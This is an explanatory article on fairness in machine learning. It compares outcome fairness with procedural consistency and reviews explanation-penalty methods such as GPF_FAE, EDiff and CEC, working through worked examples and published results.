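# Do explanation-based interventions make AI models' outcomes fairer, or only their reasoning more consistent?

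## Two kinds of fairness, and what an explanation reports

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to show why a model gave a particular answer. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally. Many researchers hope that explainable AI will make models fairer by letting people find and remove biased reasons. An explanation-based intervention changes a model, its prompt or its use by acting on explanations or on what they reveal.

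Suppose a clinic uses a model to flag patients who may have a heart condition, based on their symptoms. The model's explanations showed that it weighed the same symptoms differently in men and women, so the developers retrained it. Its explanations now list the same symptoms, with the same weights, for everyone. But it still misses half of the women who have the condition and only a fifth of the men who do.

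Whether the model is now fair depends on which kind of fairness is meant. Outcome fairness, which some papers call distributive fairness, means that a model's predictions or error rates are equal between groups. Procedural consistency, which papers often call procedural fairness, means that the model uses the same reasons in the same way for members of different groups. The clinic has procedural consistency but not outcome fairness.

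A model can also give two people the same outcome for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex that should not disadvantage a person. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

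### Four measures of outcome

The clinic is invented, so its numbers can be small. Say it sees 100 men and 100 women.

| | Sick and flagged | Sick and missed | Well but flagged | Well and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32 | 8 | 6 | 54 |
| Women | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, which here are flags. The model flags 38 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women, so the gap is 0.24. The disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. A ratio of 1 would mean parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) connects this ratio with the "80% rule" of American discrimination law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Both measures use only the flag rates and don't account for who is actually sick.

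The other two do. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of actual positive cases the model finds. The model finds 32 of 40 sick men (0.80) and 10 of 20 sick women (0.50), a gap of 0.30. The equalized odds gap also counts false alarms. The model wrongly flags 6 of 60 well men (0.10) and 4 of 80 well women (0.05), a difference of 0.05. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) averages the two differences, which gives (0.30 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.175.

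Wang's team count a model as fair on a measure when its gap is below 0.10, a cut-off from the software toolkit AI Fairness 360. The clinic fails on all three gaps. Averaging can hide a large gap, though. A model that found 80% of sick men and 62% of sick women, with the same false alarm rate for both, would have an equalized odds gap of 0.09 and would pass. The measure also doesn't distinguish which group is harmed, so in the clinic it adds a harm to women (missed illness) to a smaller harm to men (needless alarms).

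For a clinic, the equal opportunity gap probably matters most. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) built an ethics framework around a real model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care and was trained on data that were 65% male. They argue that for a serious condition needing immediate treatment, extra false alarms are easier to accept than extra misses. They also advise choosing a measure that the prevalence of the disease does not distort, such as equal opportunity. Their terms could mislead anyone comparing papers, because they use "equalized odds" for equal area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, and reserve "outcome fairness" for the health of patients after doctors have used the model.

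### Why the measures conflict

In the clinic's table, 40% of the men and 20% of the women are sick. Because these base rates differ, even a perfect model would violate demographic parity. It would flag 40 men and 20 women and make no errors, but it would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. Hardt's team criticize demographic parity for ruling out such a model. They also point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched.

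Suppose the clinic equalizes the error rates instead, so that the model finds 16 of the 20 sick women and gives false alarms to 8 of the 80 well ones. These rates match the men's, so the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps fall to zero. But the model now flags 24 women and 38 men, so the demographic parity gap is still 0.14. A flag is also correct less often for women (16 of 24, or 67%) than for men (32 of 38, or 84%).

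More engineering would not remove that last difference. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk and colleagues, 2017) explains that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, predictions that are equally trustworthy in both groups cannot also have equal error rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version of this for risk scores, using three conditions. A score of, say, 30% should mean a 30% chance in each group, the people who turn out positive should have the same average score in each group, and so should the people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and nearly the same restriction applies if they need hold only approximately. The theorem covers any way of computing the scores, by machine or by human judgement,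 so no intervention on explanations can get round it. Anyone who promises "fairer outcomes" therefore has to say which outcome they mean.

### What a feature attribution is

Most explanations in this field are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. This kind of explanation is easiest to see with a linear score, where the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

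Let the clinic's score be 10 points for chest pain plus 4 points for fatigue, with a flag at 8 points or more. In effect the model flags everyone with chest pain and nobody else. From the table, 52 of the 200 patients have chest pain (26%); say that half of them have fatigue. The average score is then 2.6 + 2 = 4.6 points. On a linear score with independent features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the attribution as a simple product:

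attribution = weight × (the patient's value − the average value)

A patient with chest pain and no fatigue gets 10 × (1 − 0.26) = +7.4 for chest pain and 4 × (0 − 0.5) = −2 for fatigue. Adding these to the average of 4.6 gives the patient's score of 10. A patient with fatigue alone gets −2.6 for chest pain and +2 for fatigue, so has a score of 4 and is not flagged.

The calculation doesn't use sex, so a man and a woman with the same symptoms get identical attributions. The clinic's model is consistent in this sense. But it misses more women than men, because half of the sick women in the example have no chest pain, compared with a fifth of the sick men.

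Most models are nonlinear, so a feature's effect depends on the values of the others. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, handles this by starting from the average prediction, revealing the patient's features one at a time, and recording how each one changes the expected prediction. Because the order matters, SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. In practice it estimates that average, because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features.

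A gradient measures only how much the output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. For a linear score, the gradient is the input's weight, but for a nonlinear one it can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output.

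Their own method, Integrated Gradients, fixes this. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline.

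These methods can disagree without either being broken. Sundararajan's team consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, because that input determines the output. SHAP splits the credit evenly, because it averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan's team call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

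One of these assumptions, about how to treat a feature whose value is not yet known, bears directly on fairness. One version of SHAP fills in the missing value from reference patients, regardless of what else is known about the patient being explained. Another uses only patients who share the features revealed so far. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when features are independent.

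In the clinic, chest pain is a proxy for sex, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. It occurs in 38% of the men and 14% of the women. Suppose sex is added to the records with a weight of zero, and fatigue is equally common in both sexes. The reference-patient version gives sex an attribution of zero. In the other version, if sex is the first feature revealed, learning that the patient is a woman lowers the expected score by 1.2 points, and the method attributes that drop to sex. An auditor using the reference-patient version would report that the model ignores sex, while one using the other version would report that the same model counts sex against women.

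### Explanation and process

An explanation is separate from the decision it explains. It is made after or alongside that decision and may describe it well or badly. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations from sample texts. Its output may be fluent and persuasive, but nothing ties it to the computation that produced the decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

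The clinic's linear score is easy to explain faithfully because the whole model is two weights and a threshold. Nobody can directly read how a large neural network reaches its decisions, so researchers test faithfulness with indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes conclusions that vary across tasks and models, and treats how to validate faithfulness as an open problem. An intervention that equalises unfaithful explanations may leave the model's decision process unchanged.

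### Where procedural fairness comes from

The idea that a procedure can be fair or unfair regardless of its result is much older than machine learning. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied how people judge ways of settling disputes. They found that the parties cared about controlling how their case was presented, not only about winning. Wang's team cite later studies in which people were more willing to support an unfair outcome when they felt that the process was fair. For the clinic, this finding is a reason to make the process fair, but also a warning that people may accept unfair outcomes because the process seems fair.

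In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for a fair procedure. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) lists them as consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, bias suppression and correctability. The consistency rule requires a procedure to treat different people alike, and to keep doing so over time. The definition that Wang's team use for models derives from this rule, and says that a model should apply similar decision logic to similar people from two groups. But a procedure can be consistent and still break the other rules. A clinic that applied the same poor test to everyone would satisfy consistency but fail on accuracy, and a patient with no way to contest a missed diagnosis would have a complaint under correctability.

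John Rawls distinguished pure from imperfect procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Procedural justice is pure when there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure. If gamblers freely place fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice because the defendant either did it or did not, and even a well-run trial can reach the wrong verdict. Medical diagnosis is like the trial. The patient either has the condition or does not, so an even-handed procedure cannot make the clinic's missed diagnoses fair. It is less clear which kind applies when the "right answer" is itself a product of past decisions, as an arrest record is.

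Machine learning researchers approached procedural fairness through a different question, asking which features people think it is fair to use at all. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States about bail decisions and ten kinds of information used by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Among the 196 respondents from an online work platform, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history, but only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% education and behaviour at school. More than half judged five of the ten features unfair, though none of the ten was race or sex.

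In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their answers, more than any other consideration. Most of their reasons were not about discrimination. They disagreed most about cause and effect, such as whether belonging to a protected group causes a feature. This disagreement makes it harder to use any method that first needs an agreed list of unfair features. The survey covers one scenario and relies on what people say they think, but a second sample, chosen to resemble the US census, ranked the features in much the same way, though with less agreement.

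In a companion paper of the same year, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined the process fairness of a model as the share of people who consider every feature it uses to be fair. Wang's team correctly object that this definition considers which features a model uses but not how it uses them. Still, the two definitions measure different things. The clinic's model would do well on both, since hardly anyone would object to using chest pain as a medical clue, but it would still miss half of the sick women.

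### What people have claimed for explanations

Deck's team collected researchers' claims about what explanations do for fairness. They searched literature from 2016 to September 2022, then followed citations until they had 175 articles. The claims fell into seven types. The broadest is that explainability helps achieve fairness, with no particular kind specified. The other six are that explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it, or build their own notions of fairness into a system, and that they inform people's judgements of fairness and improve their impressions of it.

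Deck and colleagues found the literature highly optimistic and criticised it on three counts. Many claims were vague. Many assumed without argument that using a protected attribute is wrong, although using sex or race sometimes makes predictions better for the disadvantaged group. And many relied on explanation methods for things those methods cannot do. The central error of this last kind is to treat a low attribution for a protected attribute as proof of equal outcomes. A low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes, because proxies can carry the same information and base rates can differ. The clinic's model, for example, puts no weight on sex, yet the share of sick patients it finds differs by 30 points between the sexes.

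Their evidence on impressions of fairness is more worrying. They cite an experiment in which explanations raised people's trust and their sense of fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. But their survey reviews claims. It does not pool results or estimate how often an intervention narrows a gap, and it predates several of the methods that now matter most. It gives good reason to distrust the general claim, but experiments are still needed to test the specific ones.

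Those experiments cover five kinds of intervention, which would affect the clinic in quite different ways. Developers can align explanations between groups, usually with an explanation penalty, a term in the training loss that grows when explanations differ. If the penalty compares men and women with the same symptoms, it is already zero here and changes nothing. If it compares the average man with the average woman, chest pain contributes +1.2 points for men and −1.2 for women, so the penalty pushes the model to rely on chest pain less. Developers can instead equalise the quality of explanations, so that those for women match the model as closely as those for men. They can steer which features the model uses, but would then have to decide what to do about a proxy that is also a good medical clue. With a language model, such as one that assesses patients for depression, they can write a prompt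 that asks for reasons and tells the model to disregard demographics. Or they can leave the model alone and show its explanations to the doctor, who sees "no chest pain, −2.6" for a tired woman and has to decide whether to send her home.

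## Giving similar people in different groups similar reasons

A neural network can learn to count debt more heavily against women than against men, even if nobody intended that. One remedy is to find a man and a woman whose records are otherwise alike, compare the network's reasons for the two, and train it until the reasons agree. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this remedy in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* and tested extensively how it affects outcomes.

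### Matching people and penalising the difference

Before training, the method pairs each person with the most similar member of the other group. It first rescales the features, so that income in dollars doesn't outweigh age in years, and then picks the person at the smallest distance. One person can be the match for several others.

During training, the method computes feature attributions for both members of each pair and subtracts one set from the other. Say income contributes +3 to a man's score and +1 to his match's, while debt contributes −1 and −2. The differences are 2 and 1. Their sum, 3, is the attribution disparity, meaning the size of the difference in attributions, summed over features without regard to sign. Averaging it over all k pairs gives the explanation penalty:

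L_GPF = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖e₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − e₂⁽ⁱ⁾‖₁

Here e₁⁽ⁱ⁾ and e₂⁽ⁱ⁾ are the attributions for the two people in pair i. Training then minimises

L = L_CE + α × L_GPF

where L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and α sets how much consistency counts against accuracy. The team used an α of 0.5 on every dataset in its main experiment. SHAP is too slow to rerun at every training step, so the penalty uses plain gradients as its attributions. Even so, training takes about twice as long as usual.

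A penalty on differences between plain gradients can miss a model's direct use of group membership. Suppose a linear score gives 10 points for chest pain and 5 for being a man. Its gradient is 10 and 5 for every patient, so the penalty is zero even though every man gets 5 extra points. This seems to have done no harm in these experiments, where the networks are not linear and SHAP attributions computed after training show that race, sex or marital status had almost no influence left. But anyone who applies the penalty to a simpler model should check for this problem.

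### What the consistency score measures

The team grades a finished model with a score called GPF_FAE, which Wang and colleagues defined in their earlier paper on procedural fairness. They draw 50 people at random from each group in the test data and pair each person with their nearest match in the other group, which makes 100 pairs. They compute SHAP attributions for everyone in the pairs, then measure the overall distance between the two groups' explanations with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic is large when explanations resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group.

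A permutation test then checks whether that distance is larger than expected by chance. The team shuffles all the explanations into two random piles, measures the distance between the piles, and repeats this many times. GPF_FAE is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original. If 30 shuffles in 1,000 do so, the score is 0.03. The team counts a model as inconsistent when its score is 0.05 or lower.

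The score is therefore a p-value, and a value near 1 means the test detected no difference, which does not prove that the reasons are the same. With very few pairs, the test missed unfairness in models that Wang and colleagues had deliberately made unfair, but it detected it as they added pairs. Bad matches cause the opposite error. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, a model built to be consistent scored only 0.525 because the 200 people in the test data included too few close matches. Searching all 1,000 raised the score to 0.708. The team recommends drawing matches from at least 1,000 people.

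The size of the score is also hard to interpret. Two random samples from a single population would score about 0.5 on average, so values close to 1 arise because matching makes the two sets more alike than chance would. But the score falls steadily as the team gradually raises a simple model's weight on sex or race, so it is useful for comparing versions of one model on the same data, though averages across datasets are less informative.

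### Why identical reasons can leave unequal outcomes

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 50 (in thousands of dollars). Four applicants from one group earn 40, 50, 60 and 70. Four from another group earn 30, 40, 50 and 60.

The lender uses income in the same way for everyone. Three applicants in each group, with incomes of 40, 50 and 60, have an exact match in the other group, and both applicants in each pair get the same reasons. The applicant on 70 has no exact match, but the nearest is the one on 60, and the lender approves both. The nearest match for the applicant on 30 is the one on 40, and the lender refuses both. No matched pair gets different decisions, yet the lender approves 75% of the first group and 50% of the second, a demographic parity gap of 0.25.

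Matching hides this gap because it reuses people from the range where the groups overlap. If we pair each of the eight applicants with a match, 5 of the 8 people on each side get a loan. The gap comes from the applicants at 70 and 30, and matching replaces each of them with someone closer to the middle.

Whether the gap is unfair depends on who would repay. If everyone on 50 or more would repay and nobody else would, the lender makes no mistakes and the equal opportunity gap is zero. If the applicant on 40 in the second group would also repay, the lender approves all three applicants who would repay in the first group but only two of three in the second. The equal opportunity gap is then 0.33, although the reasons haven't changed.

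Similar treatment does produce equal rates under a known condition. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) studied a rule about outcomes rather than reasons: two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them, on a scale of similarity chosen for the task. If the scale lets an income difference of 10 change the chance of approval by at most 0.1, the rule also limits the gap between the groups. Pairing the first group's 70 with the second group's 60, the 60 with the 50, and so on puts every pair 10 apart, so the two groups' approval rates can differ by at most 0.1.

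The Earthmover distance between the groups is the smallest average distance that any such pairing can achieve. Dwork and colleagues prove that their rule implies parity if and only if this distance is small. The lender's hard cut-off would break the rule on this scale, since the chance of approval jumps from 0 to 1 between 40 and 50. Dwork and colleagues' classifiers use lotteries to avoid such jumps. When the groups are far apart, parity requires an additional constraint, which can conflict with the rule. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, under stated assumptions, the most accurate predictor with parity cannot also treat similar people similarly in this sense.

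### What happened to the gaps

So a consistent process does not guarantee equal outcomes, though it may narrow the gap in outcomes if inconsistent reasons caused part of it. Wang and colleagues tested this on six public datasets and one they generated. Three of the public datasets (Bank, Default and KDD) had parity gaps below 0.10 in the raw data, so the team resampled them to make them less fair. Each figure is an average over ten runs, given first for ordinary training and then for training with the explanation penalty.

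| Dataset and groups | GPF_FAE | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
| Unfair Bank (marital status) | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 | 86.2% → 83.0% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Unfair Default (sex) | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 | 79.7% → 79.5% |
| Unfair KDD (sex) | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 | 94.0% → 92.8% |
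| LSAT (race) | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Synthetic | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
| Mean | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

Outcomes became fairer on six of the seven datasets, as measured by the parity gap, while accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points. The gap started above the usual cut-off of 0.10 for all seven models and ended below it for four.

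Three of those four are the datasets the team had made less fair by resampling, so they are weaker evidence about naturally occurring bias. The fourth is LSAT, where the task is to predict which law students pass the bar exam. *Explanation Difference* (Germino, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same records and reports about eight passes for every failure. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would therefore be right about 89% of the time and have no parity gap. The consistent model's accuracy is 89.5%, so its gap may have narrowed mainly because it predicts a pass for nearly everyone.

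On COMPAS the gap widened by 0.022, a small increase that could be noise. The ordinary model already passed comfortably with a score of 0.619, so the penalty had no detectable inconsistency to remove. Most of the features in these data correlate with race, so a model that uses them the same way across groups will still sort people partly by race.

The synthetic dataset is the most informative because the procedure for generating it is public. About half of the 20,000 people have a positive label. Two useful features depend only on the label. The advantaged group makes up 65% of the people with positive labels and 35% of those with negative labels, and a fourth feature is a noisy proxy for group membership. A consistent model should rely on the two useful features, which give no information about a person's group beyond what the label gives. It should then have the same true positive rate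 and the same false positive rate in both groups.

But 65% of one group has positive labels, compared with 35% of the other, so a model with the same error rates for both groups will still approve the first group more often. Since the labels are evenly split overall, an accuracy of 87.2% means that the true positive rate is 0.744 higher than the false positive rate. Multiplying 0.744 by the 0.30 difference in base rates predicts a parity gap of 0.223, and the team measured 0.222.

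This model should therefore be almost perfectly fair by equalized odds. Demographic parity is the only outcome measure the team gives figures for. They write that equal opportunity and equalized odds led to similar conclusions, but on the synthetic data the conclusions should differ considerably.

The team's earlier paper is the better source for error rates on real data. In it, Wang and colleagues made consistent models in a simpler way, by training only on features that had little correlation with the protected attribute. On COMPAS, the resulting model had a perfect consistency score of 1.000, but it also had a parity gap of 0.182, an equal opportunity gap of 0.162 and an equalized odds gap of 0.149. Most gaps were small on the other seven real datasets, although a Dutch census model with a consistency score of 1.000 still had a parity gap of 0.140.

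The same paper offers two repairs for a trained model. Both start by running the permutation test on one feature at a time to find those whose attributions differ between matched people. On the Adult census data, the test flagged sex and "relationship" in every run. "Relationship" is an obvious proxy for sex, since it lists about 11,000 people as a husband or a wife. Deleting the flagged features and retraining lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, while adjusting the existing model to be less sensitive to them lowered it by 1.8 points. Both repairs raised the consistency score and tended to narrow the outcome gaps, and deletion did so more.

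### Biased data, biased process

If a gap comes partly from the data and partly from the model's reasoning, researchers should be able to vary the two separately. Wang and colleagues did this by comparing all four combinations of biased or unbiased data with a consistent or inconsistent model.

For unbiased data, they set the synthetic recipe to 50% in each group and re-encoded the real records to remove information about group membership. To get an inconsistent model, they reversed the sign of the explanation penalty, so that training rewarded different reasons for matched people. This failed at first on the re-encoded records because the model had no way to tell the groups apart. They had to restore the protected attribute or assign people to two fake groups by a simulated coin toss. The table gives the range of parity gaps across datasets.

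| | Consistent model | Inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased data | 0.002 to 0.053 | 0.124 to 0.466 |
| Biased data | 0.004 to 0.261 | 0.146 to 0.342 |

Either kind of bias is enough to produce a gap. The team also concludes that an inconsistent process matters more than biased data, which is harder to accept because they chose how strongly to reward inconsistency, and a different strength would have given different gaps. The largest gap in the table, 0.466, is between two groups assigned at random. But on COMPAS, switching from a consistent model to an inconsistent one raised the gap only from 0.261 to 0.284, so nearly all of the gap was already present in the consistent model.

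The strength of the ordinary penalty, α, also affects the gap. For the biased-data row, the team raised α from 0.5 to 3 on Adult, and the gap fell from 0.154 to 0.055. They don't report how this affected accuracy.

The two biases can also add up or cancel. Suppose the lender from the income example adds 10 to everyone's income in the first group. It then approves 100% of that group and 50% of the other, and the gap doubles to 0.50. If it adds 10 to the second group instead, it approves 75% of each and the gap disappears, but two people who both earn 40 get different answers. If it adds 20 to the second group, it approves 100% of that group and 75% of the first.

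Wang's team found this pattern with logistic regression, a simple model whose weights they could set by hand. With no weight on the protected attribute, the model was consistent, but some gap remained. Adding weight in favour of the advantaged group widened the gap. Increasing weight in favour of the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap, then reversed it. They found the same result on the synthetic data, where they tried 2,500 combinations of data bias and process bias.

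This explains what happened when the team trained models for parity directly, using three standard methods. One adds the parity gap to the loss, another imposes parity as a constraint, and the third trains a second network to guess people's group from the model's predictions and rewards the model when the guesses are wrong. All three cut the parity gap sharply, but none made the reasons consistent. On COMPAS and LSAT, the ordinary models had passed the consistency test and the new ones failed it. SHAP attributions showed that they failed because belonging to the disadvantaged group now counted in a person's favour, like the lender's bonus of 10.

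The team would rather clean the data first and then train a consistent model, a combination that gave the smallest gaps in the table. But they report no accuracy for those models, and re-encoding the features cannot correct wrong labels, such as those in medical records that understate one group's illness. These results are more immediately useful for diagnosis. If a model passes a good consistency test and still has a large gap, more work on its reasons is unlikely to close it.

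### Comparing a person with an altered copy

Matching needs enough data to find everyone a close counterpart. Germino and colleagues instead create each counterpart by copying the person's record and changing only the protected attribute. They then compare the model's explanations for the original and the copy. Their measure, Explanation Difference (EDiff), is the disparity in attributions between the two, averaged over everyone, and is ideally zero.

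They train with a loss made of three equally weighted parts:

L = L_F1 + L_SP + L_EDiff

L_F1 rewards a high F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances the share of positive predictions that are correct against the share of actual positives that the model finds. L_SP is the demographic parity gap, and L_EDiff is the explanation penalty. A second network, trained alongside the model, estimates the SHAP values to get them quickly enough, a technique called FastSHAP.

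An altered copy keeps all of the original's proxies, so a man listed in the census as a husband becomes a woman listed as a husband. If a model ignores the protected attribute, the original and the copy get the same prediction for the same reasons, and a faithful explainer gives an EDiff of zero however much the model relies on proxies. The lender in the income example would have an EDiff of zero and a parity gap of 0.25. Germino and colleagues include the parity term because they know that equal treatment can leave unequal results.

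To see what each term contributes, they trained eight versions of the model on nine public datasets, with ten random splits of each dataset, and ranked the versions on every measure. These are the average ranks of five versions, where 1 is best and 8 is worst.

| Terms in the loss | F1 | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | EDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 2.07 | 6.67 | 6.36 | 7.28 |
| F1 and parity | 2.53 | 5.33 | 5.09 | 6.11 |
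| F1 and EDiff | 3.50 | 5.65 | 5.29 | 5.32 |
| All three | 4.17 | 4.30 | 4.67 | 4.62 |
| EDiff only | 6.80 | 4.22 | 4.30 | 3.82 |

The best test of the explanation penalty is to compare the first row with the third. Adding EDiff improved the average rank on both outcome measures about as much as adding the parity term did, so outcomes probably became more equal. But ranks don't show by how much, and a rank can improve by a whole place when the gap between groups has barely changed.

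Some of the improvement may also come from worse predictions. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no parity gap, no equalized odds gap and no differences to explain. The version trained only on parity came second of the eight on EDiff, although it wasn't trained on explanations, and Germino and colleagues note that it had no predictive value. The version trained only on EDiff also predicted badly, and it ranked last of the eight on GPF_FAE, which measures another kind of consistency.

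In the main result, the full method was the best choice under 59% of all possible weightings of F1, parity and EDiff. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because none of the competing methods trains on EDiff. A comparison on law school data is more persuasive. Adversarial debiasing, the method with the second network that guesses people's group, and the full EDiff method produced about equally fair outcomes, with tiny parity gaps of 0.0003 and 0.0027, but their reasons differed. Adversarial debiasing had an EDiff of 0.43, against 0.03 for the full method, and it achieved parity by marking men down to offset their advantage on other features.

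### Comparing borrowers with the same record

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, return to real matches but choose them more carefully. Their method for lending, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), considers people from the other group who have the same true label as the applicant (both repaid, say, or both defaulted). It then picks the one whose financial features, such as income and loan size, are closest to the applicant's. Experts choose the features and leave out likely proxies such as postcode.

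The method then compares the two people's Integrated Gradients, which are measured from a baseline. Using each group's own average as the baseline would distort the comparison. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of an applicant who earns 60 in a group that averages 50, and a match who earns 62 in a group that averages 55. Even if the model weighs income identically for both, their attributions would be 10 and 7. With a shared baseline of 50, the attributions are 10 and 12, which differ by 2, just as the incomes do.

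Next, the method scales each person's attributions to the same overall length. The CEC score is half the distance between the two people's scaled attributions, so it runs from 0 for identical reasons to 1 for opposite ones. Because scaling removes differences in size, the score is 0 if income and savings contribute 4 and 2 points for one person and 2 and 1 for the other, even though the first person gained twice as many points. Training adds the squared CEC score and a penalty on unequal error rates to the usual prediction loss.

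On German Credit, three standard methods for equalising outcomes left about 90% of applicants with the same decision as their match but different reasons, compared with 17% for CEC. The 90% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the matching used only seven of the 20 features. A model that uses one of the other features in the same way for everyone will still give different attributions to two matched people who differ on it.

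Popoola and Sheppard define the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two error-rate differences rather than their average. Compared with an ordinary network, the full method, which includes the penalty on error rates, changed outcomes as follows:

| Dataset | CEC score | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 0.210 → 0.018 | 0.826 → 0.815 |
| Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 0.124 → 0.062 | 0.678 → 0.656 |
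| Synthetic | 0.293 → 0.275 | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.937 → 0.951 |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.360 → 0.159 | 0.006 → 0.008 | 0.989 → 0.968 |

Error rates became more equal on three datasets and stayed nearly equal on the fourth. But these results cannot show that consistent reasons were responsible, because the loss also penalised unequal error rates directly. On Adult, a standard method with no explanation penalty reached a smaller gap in error rates (0.048), though its F1 was somewhat lower. (For mortgages, the paper's text gives the final CEC score as 0.26 rather than 0.159.)

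Popoola and Sheppard tested the explanation penalty alone on German Credit. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.2615 to exactly zero, while F1 rose from 0.8205 to 0.8235. They take this as a sign that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, "from which outcome fairness follows naturally".

A simpler explanation may be that the model approved every applicant. In German Credit, 70% of the labels are positive, so such a model would be right about 70% of applicants and would miss no good borrower, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235. Its equalized odds gap would be exactly zero, since it would approve all the good and bad borrowers in both groups. Both numbers match the reported result to the last digit. Popoola and Sheppard themselves observe that a heavier explanation penalty pushed the model towards giving nearly everyone the same prediction. That seems to have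 already happened here, and if so, the experiment is no evidence that consistent reasons lead to fair outcomes. In their survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard are more careful, and list the fairness of the model itself among the things that fair explanations cannot guarantee.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a related method that doesn't need matched people. It computes Integrated Gradients for the same person once from each group's average profile, and penalises the difference between the results. Since the person doesn't change, the whole difference comes from the baselines, which is the effect that the CEC method is designed to remove. The penalty will tend to push a model away from features whose typical values differ between the groups, much as a penalty on group averages does.

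## Giving groups the same reasons on average

Comparing whole groups includes everyone, even the people at the ends of the range whom penalties on matched pairs can miss. A developer can average each feature's contribution over all the men, do the same for all the women, and train the model until the averages agree. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a common type of neural network, if the average contributions agree, the average scores must agree too, which matching does not guarantee.

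### From average reasons to average scores

The networks in question classify medical images. Most of such a network is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, z₁ to z_D. The final layer is a linear score like the clinic's, with a weight w for each number and an added constant b:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D + b

The contribution of feature k is w_k × z_k, so the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. The features here are quantities the encoder has learned to compute, and they may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise.

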